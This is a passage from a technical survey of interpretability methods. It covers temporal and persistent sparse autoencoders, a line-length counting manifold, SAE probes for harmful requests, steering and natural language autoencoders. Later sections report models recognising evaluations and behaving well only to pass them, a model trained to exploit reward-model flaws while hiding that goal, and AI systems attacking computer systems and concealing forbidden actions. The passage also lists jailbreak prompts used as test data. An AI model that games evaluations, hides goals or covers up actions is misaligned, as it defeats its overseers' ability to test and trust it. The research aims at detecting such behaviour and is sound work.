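In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) joined an extract from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and an extract from the Bhagavad Gita, and ran a Matryoshka dictionary on the combined text. The dictionary's most active features fired in all three passages, and their strengths jumped from token to token, so they gave little sign of where the subject changed.

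### What attention already carries

A dictionary may not need to look at neighbouring tokens, because attention heads have already copied information from them into each activation. GPT-4o's toxic persona feature supports this, since it seems to track a speaker even though it comes from an ordinary TopK dictionary.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of a feature's signal remains after the feature fires. They took the dot product of each activation with the feature's direction and computed

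$$R(\tau) = \frac{\text{average } \tau \text{ tokens after firing} - \text{overall average}}{\text{average when firing} - \text{overall average}}$$

If the overall average is 1, the average on firing is 5 and the average ten tokens later is 2, then $R(10)$ is 0.25, meaning a quarter of the increase remains. In Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, $R$ fell more slowly in real documents than in sentences strung together from different documents. The signal therefore depends on the wider context as well as the sentence, although some of it may come from the feature firing again when the topic recurs.

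The reply is right that each activation carries context, but the ordinary dictionary captures only part of that context. When Luo and colleagues added a scaled copy of earlier feature activations to an SAE's reconstruction, the error on later tokens fell. It didn't fall when the earlier activations came from unrelated documents.

### Rewarding features that stay on

Bhalla and colleagues change only the training loss. They reserve 20% of the features for high-level concepts and train this group like the smaller part of a Matryoshka dictionary. They then reward the group for having similar activity on neighbouring tokens. For a batch of $N$ passages, the main part of the new term is

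$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the high-level features on a token in passage $i$ and those on the preceding token in passage $j$. With two passages, a similarity of 0.9 within each and 0.1 between them gives a loss of 0.37. If the features were the same everywhere, all the similarities would be 1 and the loss would be 0.69. A feature that is always on therefore gains nothing, and the features have to distinguish one passage from another.

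The researchers trained dictionaries of about 16,000 features on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 20 active per token. On Gemma the results were:

| | Temporal | Matryoshka | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 75% | 75% | 76% |
| Jumpiness, all features | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Jumpiness, high-level group | 0.10 | 0.15 | – |
| Jumpiness, remaining features | 0.15 | 0.12 | – |
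| Score of automatic labels | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

"Jumpiness" is the largest change in a feature's strength between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation itself. The new loss sorts features into a slow group and a fast group, but across all features the temporal dictionary is no smoother than the ordinary one.

This sorting made simple classifiers trained on a few features better at identifying the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from, with little or no loss in identifying parts of speech. In tests on 30 features, steering with the high-level group also kept the text more coherent than steering with ordinary features, which often made the model repeat a word.

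However, the results depend on which tokens are compared. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random recent one instead of its immediate neighbour, accuracy on Pythia rose by 0.11 for identifying the question and fell by 0.10 for parts of speech. The method also needs pairs of neighbouring activations, so batches must be smaller for the same memory, and the researcher must choose in advance how many features should be slow.

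The trained dictionary still processes one token at a time, so a topic feature can stay active through a passage only if each token's activation contains enough information to activate it. This further supports the reply about attention. In a text made of unrelated extracts, some features stayed active after the subject changed. The researchers suggest that the model was still carrying information from the earlier extract.

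### Predicting each activation from the past

Lubana and colleagues change the architecture instead. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits the features at token $t$ into a part $z_{p,t}$ that an attention layer predicts from earlier activations and a novel part $z_{n,t}$ that a sparse autoencoder finds in what is left. With the decoder directions as the columns of a matrix $D$, the loss at each token is

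$$\lVert x_t - D\,(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t}) \rVert^2 + \lambda R(z_{n,t})$$

Only the novel part has to be sparse. If a story has been about a lost dog for 200 tokens, the predicted part can represent the dog without a sparsity limit, and the novel part can record that the current word is "and".

On Gemma 2 2B, this method reconstructed activations about as accurately as ordinary dictionaries did. On web text, the predicted part made up about 80% of the reconstruction's size but explained only 17% of the variance by itself, compared with 66% for the novel part. Much of the predicted part is therefore large but changes little.

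The team tested the method on text whose structure they knew:

- In 50 stories that GPT-5 wrote with clear breaks between events, the predicted part was much more similar for two tokens from the same event than for two from different events. Ordinary features showed little similarity in either case.
- "The old man the boat" is hard to read because "man" is the verb. The predicted part related the subject, verb and object in nearly the same way here as in the easier "The sailors man the boat", while ordinary features related them very differently.
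- In a long list of words produced by a random walk on a small network, the predicted part recovered the network's layout. Replacing the last word's code with that of another word changed the model's predictions as expected for four of the nine words, and no other kind of code managed this at all.

The story result is weaker than it looks, because the predicted part is a weighted average over earlier tokens. Two neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context, so their averages would be similar even if the model didn't represent events. Averaging recent words would also bring neighbours on the network closer together. The replacement test avoids this problem because it measures an effect on the model, but it succeeded for fewer than half of the words.

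The predicted part isn't sparse, so it can't be read as a short list of features. The researchers mostly study it through similarity maps and plots. Training on Llama often failed because the novel part dominated, until they changed the way they limited active features. The method also worked less well in a deep layer. They suggest that late layers discard context that isn't needed to predict the next word, in which case ordinary dictionaries may suit those layers well.

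### Features with a memory, and features for a whole reply

Luo and colleagues let training decide how long each feature lasts. In their dictionary, feature $j$ has a state that mixes its previous value with its new activation $a_j$:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j\, h_j^{(t-1)} + (1 - \lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)}$$

In this formula, $\lambda_j$ is a learned number between 0 and 1, not the weight of a penalty. Suppose a feature fires once at 10 and then stops. With $\lambda_j = 0.9$, its state starts at 1 and is still 0.35 ten tokens later. With $\lambda_j = 0.1$, it starts at 9 and falls to 0.09 after two tokens. Learning $\lambda_j$ adds only one parameter per feature, about 16,000 in all. Luo and colleagues put the attention layer in Temporal Feature Analysis at about a billion parameters for a dictionary of the same size.

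After training, most features faded quickly. The slowest 1% held information about the wider context, and a classifier using the slowest features predicted the current subject nearly as well as one using features that researchers had picked with the help of subject labels. Slow features also kept a record of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document to hijack a model that reads it. This could help with monitoring, but the record is stored in the dictionary, so a slow feature can still be active because of something that happened 50 tokens ago, even if the model's current activation no longer contains any trace of it.

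In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) average the activations over each message in a conversation and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on these averages instead of on individual tokens. Averaging preserves what stays constant across the message and largely cancels details that vary from token to token. For example, if a topic has strength 1 at every token and each token adds an independent random vector of length 5, averaging over 100 tokens shrinks the random part to about 0.5.

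They trained this dictionary on activations from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, using about 1.6 million messages to and from chatbots. One test message gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, but the right answer is 88. In a per-token dictionary, this message activated features for digits and numerical reasoning. In the averaged dictionary, it activated a feature labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles".

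The label doesn't establish that the model represents its own mistake. Claude wrote the label after reading the messages on which the feature fires most strongly, and it could identify the wrong answers from the text alone. If chatbots usually get these puzzles wrong, a feature for the type of puzzle would get the same label. Checking whether the feature also fires on the correct answer would help distinguish the two. Der and colleagues also chose their examples by browsing for clear contrasts.

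Averaging loses nearly all the detail within a message. On single tokens, the averaged dictionary's squared error was 1.8 times the squared length of the activation, so a reconstruction of all zeros would have been more accurate. A combined version, in which half the features must also reconstruct the average, had an error of 0.167 on single tokens, close to the per-token dictionary's 0.162.

### A count that runs along a curve

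All of these methods still give each feature a single direction. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes a quantity that needs more than one, the number of characters in the current line. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses this count to decide where to break lines in fixed-width text. In the paper's main example, lines can hold 50 characters, and the last one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". It is 42 characters long, so a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, and Haiku starts a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, "tin" brings the line only to 46, and Haiku writes the word on the same line.

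The model receives tokens, not characters, and the input doesn't include the length of each token. To tell whether the next word fits on the current line, the model has to count the characters already there, work out the line width from earlier lines, estimate how much room is left and compare that with the word's length.

Haiku represents the character count in several dimensions, although a linear probe, which reads only one direction, predicted the count very accurately after layer 1, with an $R^2$ of 0.985. The dictionary contained ten features for the count, each active over a range. On the word "called", for example, one feature for roughly 35 to 55 characters was active along with another for 45 to 65. The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the 150 averages lie along a winding curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. Such a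 curve is a manifold, a shape that looks like a line or a flat surface when seen close up. Together, the ten features reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks.

A circle in two dimensions shows how this works. Place each count on the circle at two degrees per character, so that 40 is at 80° and 60 is at 120°, and suppose the dictionary has a feature pointing at each of these. The strengths needed to rebuild the counts in between are:

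| Count | "40" feature | "60" feature |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 0 |
| 45 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 55 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| 60 | 0 | 1 |

The count is equally present in every row, and its value depends on the balance between the two features. The "40" feature weakens from 40 onwards, so someone who looked only at that feature might conclude that the concept was fading.

The circle also shows why the model might need more than one dimension. To detect that a line is nearly full, an attention head has to compare the count $i$ with the width $k$. If its weights turn the count's vector by 10°, which is five characters, the dot product with the width's vector is

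$$\cos\big(2^\circ \times (i + 5 - k)\big)$$

For a width of 50, the dot product is 1 at a count of 45 and falls to 0.64 at 20. The same rotation works for every width. If the count and the width lay on a single line, the dot product would be proportional to $i \times k$, which grows with the count and has no peak just before the limit.

Haiku has heads that work much like this. Before a head applies its weights, the vectors for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the vector for each count lines up almost perfectly with the vector for a slightly larger width, and the head attends to the earlier line break. One head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

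A single line would also be a poor way to store 150 values. Equal spacing would make the vector for 150 far longer than the vector for 1, and the rescaling before each layer would squeeze the larger values together. A plain circle also crowds the values, with neighbouring counts only two degrees apart in the example. The curve winds through six dimensions, which keeps the vectors at similar lengths and the counts further apart.

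### Changing the count

To check that Haiku uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the six-dimensional space from an early layer. This did substantial damage only where the next token was a line break, so the space matters mainly for this task. They then changed the count directly. With $\mu_c$ as the average activation for count $c$, they replaced the activation $a$ near the end of the aluminum sentence by

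$$a' = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

With the text unchanged, changing $c$ changed whether Haiku broke the line. Making the change only within the six dimensions was enough. This intervention is more specific than the Golden Gate experiment because it sets a quantity to another ordinary value instead of pushing one direction far beyond its normal range.

The team also used the mechanism to predict an error. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", which marks positions in files that list changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of 180 other two-character insertions had a moderate effect and left the line break as the most likely token. The most disruptive ones were mostly related to code or used as separators.

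*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports other evidence from a small transformer trained only to break lines. The model's counting curve appeared at about the same time as accurate line breaks, and early in training, removing the space representing the count had no effect.

Gurnee and colleagues doubt that they would have found the curve without features. They had started with probes, but trained them on the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of line width and current position. The features led them to the right ones. The top examples were little help, because dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and their roles became clear only on artificial text with known counts. A graph of separate features describes the same computation accurately but with needless complexity, which the researchers call a "complexity tax". Removing it took a lot of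 work even for an easily measured quantity, and a story's plot or a speaker's aim has no obvious scale to compare features against.

### How many features a curve gets

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a dictionary can cover such a curve. A small group of features can span the whole space that contains it, or many features can each cover a short stretch of the curve.

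The sparsity penalty favours features that each cover a short stretch of a curve. Four features at right angles can rebuild any point on a circle of radius 1, but halfway between two of them their strengths add up to 1.41. With eight features the largest total is 1.08, and with sixteen it is 1.02. Further doublings keep lowering it, by less each time. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) finds the same slight reduction in loss on an artificial circle and warns that a dictionary might use features on the circle that could have represented rarer concepts. If that happens in real models, some of the new features in a larger dictionary will be finer divisions of quantities that the smaller one already covered.

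### Circles of weekdays

The earlier paper *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) used sparse autoencoders to find circular representations of the days of the week and the months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to add days or months, and that the circles represent time as continuous.

Later work has qualified both claims. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B has a circle of months but doesn't use it to add. When asked for the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 in ordinary base-10 arithmetic and then converts 14 to February. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether positions between two days on the same model's weekday circle mean anything. Mentioning a time of day moved the activation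 by at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push along a separate direction for time of day changed it by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

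This objection applies less to the line-breaking result, because Gurnee and colleagues replaced one count with the average activation for another real count, so their intervention doesn't depend on points between counts. Gupta and colleagues also note that weekdays are separate by nature, and that a concept such as colour might behave differently.

### Reading a list of features

The transcoder features for ranges of start years in GPT-2 look like pieces of one quantity, like the character-count features. Plotting every candidate feature's activation against the start year would show whether their ranges overlap and together cover the quantity. The features' top examples can't show this.

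Ablating a single feature can also mislead. At a count of 50 in the circle example, the "40" and "60" features both have strength 0.53. Setting the "40" feature to zero leaves a vector that points towards 60 at about half strength, so the ablation changes the count without removing it. An experimenter who sees a small effect might wrongly conclude that the model hardly uses the count. To test whether the model uses it at all, the experimenter has to remove or replace the whole group of features.

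A feature that fires on one word may be a brief sign of something that lasts. If a deception feature fires on one word of a reply but not on the next, that isn't evidence that the deception has ended. Measuring the activation along the feature's direction on the tokens where it doesn't fire, as Luo and colleagues did, would show whether the signal is gone or is still present but no longer among the few features the dictionary marks as active.

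## Detecting and steering: features compared with probes and prompts

Someone who wants to detect requests for help with a crime can label a few thousand requests as harmful or harmless and train a linear probe on the model's activations. To get a model to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, they can ask it to in a prompt. Both methods take far less compute than training a dictionary with millions of features, so a dictionary is worth training only if it offers something they don't.

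Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, tested whether they make some useful task easier. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose this test because they had no list of true features to check a dictionary against. They reasoned that SAEs should already help with some useful task if they will eventually help with hard problems, such as catching a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. They published their results in 2025.

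### Harmful requests and disguised harmless ones

The task was to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. For an activation $x$, an ordinary linear probe computes the score

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

with one learned weight for each of the 3,584 dimensions. The team called this a dense probe and compared it with a sparse probe on SAE features,

$$s(x) = \sum_{i \in S} v_i\, f_i(x) + b$$

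where $S$ is a small set of $k$ features. A dense probe has plenty of room to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. The team expected a probe on a few meaningful features to be less prone to this, and therefore to do better on requests of a new kind. To find out, they made the final test differ from the training data in several ways:

| | Training and validation | Out-of-distribution test |
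|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | HarmBench | AdvBench |
| Harmless requests | Alpaca | Internal chat data, and requests that sound toxic but aren't |
| Jailbreaks | A prompt called "AIM", two role-plays, a nonsense suffix | "Evil confidant", and a prompt by a jailbreaker known as Pliny |
| Harmless disguises | "How many words are in this text?", "Ignore this instruction" | "Repeat this in capitals", "List synonyms" |
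| Number of prompts | 4,046 and 1,014 | 3,850 |

The disguises make a harmful request harmless without changing its words, by asking the model only to count the words of a dangerous question instead of answering it. With the jailbreaks, the request stays harmful even if the model no longer refuses it. A probe that reacts to alarming vocabulary will fail on the disguises, and one that detects refusal will fail on successful jailbreaks.

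The team measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the new kinds of request.

No single SAE feature could separate even the training data that well. With somewhere between 5 and 20 features, the sparse probes became nearly perfect on familiar data but did noticeably worse on the new requests, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The public Gemma Scope dictionaries had not been trained on the model's own replies in conversation, so the researchers also fine-tuned them on chat data, which closed about half of the gap.

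### Why the features lost

The features miss some of the relevant information. When the researchers trained a dense probe on the SAE's copy $\hat{x}$ instead of on $x$, its AUROC fell by only 0.002 on validation data but by 0.048 on the new requests, where it went from ranking about one pair in 1,000 wrongly to about one in 20. So part of the information that lets the dense probe generalise is in the SAE's error, the part of $x$ missing from $\hat{x}$. A test on familiar data would hardly have revealed this.

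Harmful intent also may not correspond to any small set of features. Suppose it raises the average strength of 100 features by half a standard deviation each, and the features are independent and normally distributed. A single feature then gives an AUROC of 0.64, 20 features give 0.94, and all 100 give 0.9998. A dense probe can do better than a sparse one in this case because it can add up many weak signals, most of which a sparse probe has to ignore.

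Scattered signals can't be the whole explanation, though, because a few features were enough on familiar data. Smith and colleagues suggest that the dictionary may represent accidental patterns just as well as harmful intent, in which case training a sparse probe wouldn't favor the features that still work on new data. In an early version of the experiment, for example, a feature that fired on question marks was one of the best at separating the two datasets, because only Alpaca contained questions and every harmful example was an instruction. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison.

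The clean-up used the dictionary but also helped the dense probe, which might otherwise have learned the same accidental patterns, so the comparison somewhat understates the dictionary's usefulness. The dense probe also scored nearly perfectly, which left an SAE probe almost no room to do better. The experiment shows that SAEs were unnecessary for this task and that the team's argument for expecting them to generalise better was wrong, but it is weaker evidence about tasks on which ordinary probes struggle.

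### Harder datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for tasks where SAE features improve probes. They took more than a hundred classification datasets and made them harder in four ways: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. If an SAE's dictionary already contains the model's concepts, it should help most under these conditions, because the probe has less to learn from the labels. On average, probes on SAE features did worse than ordinary probes under all four.

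SAE probes did outperform other methods on some datasets, so they could still be worth using alongside them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested this by comparing ensembles of several methods with and without SAE probes, and found that the ensembles with SAE probes did not consistently do better. This result is more damaging than the averages, because a method that is worse overall can still improve an ensemble.

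The team also tried uses that seemed to suit SAEs better, such as finding bad data. One feature predicted whether a sentence was grammatical about as accurately as the labels in a standard dataset, because so many of those labels were wrong. But simple methods without an SAE worked about as well for finding such problems. For example, reading the texts that an ordinary probe scores highest also reveals accidental patterns like the question marks.

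If a dangerous question comes early in a long prompt and small talk follows, the activation on the last token may contain little information about the question. Taking each feature's maximum activation over all the tokens preserves that information. Researchers at Anthropic found that this gave SAE features a slight advantage at detecting misuse of biology. But when Kantamneni and colleagues compared the same technique with probes that learn which tokens to attend to, SAE features no longer had a systematic advantage.

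*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a pattern in which promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the team tried hard to find a good alternative. This discouraged the team, who had wanted SAEs to win. The post also suggests that a dictionary's reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to its usefulness, although newer designs are mostly compared on how accurately they reconstruct activations with a given number of features.

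Earlier positive results look weaker in this light. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* lists three from 2024. One used circuits of features to remove bias from a classifier, another found misaligned features in a model of human preferences, and the third stopped a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labelled data was scarce. Each studied a single case, and the strength of the alternatives they compared SAEs with varied widely. Smith and colleagues add that "is a regular expression" is a simple concept that an SAE probably captures easily. Harmful intent is a vaguer concept, and more useful to detect.

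### Steering with a prompt, a pair of prompts or a feature

Writing an instruction in the prompt is an even simpler way to steer a model. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, tests how well different methods detect a given concept in Gemma 2 models and how well they make the models write about it. Prompting steered the models best, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and use the difference as a probe. SAE features weren't competitive at either task. Smith and colleagues count this among the results that changed their minds about SAEs.

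Part of the problem was the choice of features. A feature's label describes the text on which it fires, but the feature may have little influence on what the model writes next. Later in 2025, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov showed that SAE steering improves a great deal when researchers choose features by their effect on the output, and that it can then compete with methods trained on labelled examples. This fits the persona experiments of Vetter and colleagues, in which most of the features picked by label did little when steered. Even when a dictionary has good labels, someone still has to test the candidate features before using them for steering.

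Some problems are hard to solve with an instruction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and others at DeepMind published in December 2025, describes one that arose at Anthropic before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them.

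Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore steered the model away from representing that it was in a test. A common way to get a direction for this is to run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and subtract one activation from the other:

$$v = x_{\text{test}} - x_{\text{real}}$$

Subtracting a multiple of $v$ while the model runs then weakens whatever distinguishes the two. With this kind of steering, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. Anthropic's best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and SAE features did not beat it. Nanda and colleagues note that it is hard to tell in such experiments whether the model has stopped recognising the test or is misbehaving as a side effect of the steering. The 8% is therefore not a precise estimate of what the model would do outside tests. This uncertainty applies equally to vectors from SAE features, so it doesn't change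 how they compare with the prompt-pair vector.

### Finding what nobody looked for

In all of these tests, the researcher starts with a concept in mind. That favours probes and instructions, because a person who can name a concept can usually write examples of it or ask for it. A dictionary needs no labels, and its features may include concepts that nobody would have thought to collect examples of. A researcher training a probe for harmful intent would have had little reason to look for question marks. Similarly, when a team at OpenAI compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice, they didn't have to guess that a villainous persona would appear.

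This advantage extends to other models. Smith and colleagues point out that an accidental pattern such as the question marks is a property of the dataset, so a researcher can find it with a public dictionary for Gemma 2 and then train a probe on a larger model that has no dictionary.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested directly whether investigators could discover a model's hidden goal. They taught a model about flaws in the scoring systems that developers use to train chatbots, then trained it to exploit some of them. Four teams who didn't know about this goal had to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, with methods that included SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing answers, and searches of the training data. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists extracting a hidden goal among the uses of SAEs, along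 with discovering that models plan ahead and represent whether they know facts about a person or place.

The game is a better test of understanding than a classification score because the teams had to work out which concept to look for. However, it doesn't isolate the contribution of SAEs, since the teams also had other tools. They also knew that something was wrong, which gave them a reason to keep searching that an auditor of an ordinary model may not have.

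Dictionary features have also helped to explain odd behaviour in a released model. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence before each question suggesting that the user would use the answer to cause harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, close to chance.

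The researchers traced the change to attention. An attention head weights an earlier token by comparing a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at that token. Harm features on the key side combined with refusal features on the query side to reduce attention to the correct answer. A single refusal feature was responsible on the query side, and steering it negatively brought accuracy back to 93%.

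A refusal direction computed from a pair of contrasting prompts might have raised accuracy too. The features added an account of where refusal enters the computation, which a probe for "the model is refusing" wouldn't give. Attribution graphs with frozen attention patterns also leave out this sort of step.

### Descriptions in prose

By 2026, dictionaries also had competition in discovery. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compresses an activation into a few paragraphs of English instead of a list of features, then rebuilds the activation from that text.

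A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbaliser starts as a full copy of the model under study. It receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token's embedding, and it writes a description. The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $R$ the reconstructor, training minimises the average of

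$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because its input has never included a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many pieces of text. They trained the verbaliser to write each summary from the activation on the text's last token, and the reconstructor to produce that activation from the summary. After this training, the reconstructed activations explained about 30% to 40% of the variance in the originals.

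The two models then train together. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation and learns by reinforcement to favour those that help the reconstructor copy it more accurately. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. An extra KL penalty helps keep the text readable, which the main objective doesn't require. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

A description can combine ideas freely, whereas an SAE can only weight entries in a fixed list, some of which lack a clear label. This freedom helped when Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to a prompt in English. In the Russian case, the descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian, well before it wrote any Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, but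 the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed vodka to champagne. The descriptions led the researchers to examine the training data, where they found English translations of prompts paired with untranslated replies. The faulty data is unusually good support for the interpretation, because it existed whether or not the descriptions were accurate.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether a description relates to what the model does next. They returned to the couplet about a carrot and a starving rabbit, this time with Opus 4.6, and took the description of the activation at the line break. In it, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and steered the model along the difference between the two outputs. When the steering was strong enough, "mouse"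 and "house" became the most common endings, but it worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

### Details that the verbaliser invents

NLA descriptions can contain false statements about the text the model has read. They tend to get the theme right and the details wrong. For example, if the text is about a historical dynasty, a description may name a king the text never mentions.

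The training objective can favour a false statement over a vague but true one if the false one gives a more accurate reconstruction. Suppose the activation is a vector of length one in the direction for the dynasty. If a vague but true phrase leads the reconstructor to produce 0.6 of that vector, the squared error is $0.4^2 = 0.16$. If a false statement that names the king leads it to produce 0.9 of the vector plus 0.2 in an unrelated direction, the error is only $0.1^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.05$. The researchers put more trust in claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens, which are more often true, and read single descriptions mainly for their themes.

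Invented details are a bigger problem when nobody can check the claim, as when NLAs are used to look for signs that a model suspects a test without saying so. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, Opus 4.6 refused to blackmail an engineer in one scenario and never mentioned that the situation might be artificial, but the NLA descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In ten of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated awareness of a test more than 5% of the time. The model's written reasoning hardly ever mentioned it in most of the evaluations.

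There is no direct way to confirm such a reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these descriptions were more common in evaluations than in real conversations, and less common after they made a test more realistic. We would expect this if the NLA detects a suspicion in the model. But the verbaliser is a capable language model, so it might recover the outline of an artificial-looking scenario from the activation and add the suspicion itself, which would produce much the same pattern. A more direct test is to steer against the supposed suspicion and see whether the behaviour changes, as in the audit of Sonnet 4.5.

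The team also had automated agents investigate a model with deliberately implanted misalignment, adapted from earlier work by Marks and colleagues. Agents with access to an NLA found the root cause more often than agents with the alternative tools. They could succeed even when the data that had made the model misaligned was not available during the investigation or used to train the NLA. The researchers say this was not true of the earlier work. This is useful because an outside auditor may not have the training data, and the developer may not know which part of it caused the problem. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe another recent alternative to dictionaries, the Jacobian lens, which uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model represents there.

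### New priorities at DeepMind and Anthropic

After the test on harmful requests, DeepMind's team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority. Smith and colleagues said that no single negative result would have persuaded them, but that if SAEs were a major advance in interpretability, it should not have been so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler tools. They were similarly pessimistic about transcoders and crosscoders. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, and thought Matryoshka dictionaries had made real progress on absorption.

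*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* turned this experience into a general policy. Researchers should choose a concrete task that indicates progress towards making advanced AI safe, try prompting, probing and simple steering first, and develop something more complex only if those fail. The team thought it had learned little from improving the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, because nobody could say how much a given reduction in error mattered. DeepMind still released the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders in the same month, so it hasn't dropped dictionaries altogether.

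*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this policy selects for methods that score well, whether or not they explain anything. Methods that look inside a model take a lot of resources, so if they have to compete with methods that don't look inside, researchers will keep only the ones with good scores. The essay counts NLAs as a failure by both standards, because one can't trace which part of an activation led to a statement and the verbaliser can fabricate the thoughts it is supposed to report.

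The objection applies well to classification, where a dense probe can score 0.999 without showing its user how the model represents harm. It applies less to the auditing game, which DeepMind's team gives as an example of a task that measures understanding. In that game, an investigator succeeds by discovering something true about a model, and simple methods are judged by the same standard.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the preceding year, it had shifted substantially towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction.

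Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch less. Claude and other systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. A linear probe can monitor for a known kind of misbehaviour, given enough labelled examples. Investigators trying to explain unexpected behaviour don't have those examples, so they need a method of discovery, such as a dictionary or an NLA.

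## Thirteen transcoders compared with the model's own neurons

A dictionary is a separate network from the model it describes, so a surprising feature may come from how the dictionary was trained and not from the model. Two earlier, simpler checks are training the dictionary again from a different random start and training it on a model that has learned nothing. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared features with the model's own neurons, which don't raise this doubt because they are part of the model. They used 13 open transcoders (networks that imitate an MLP layer through a few active features) for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, and found that many of the most active features were close copies of single neurons.

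### A second dictionary from the same data

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. Because the order of features in each autoencoder is arbitrary, the researchers used a standard algorithm to pair each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in another, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder row and decoder direction both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

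Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features each, for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. So the Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues found again in a second model may have been unusually stable.

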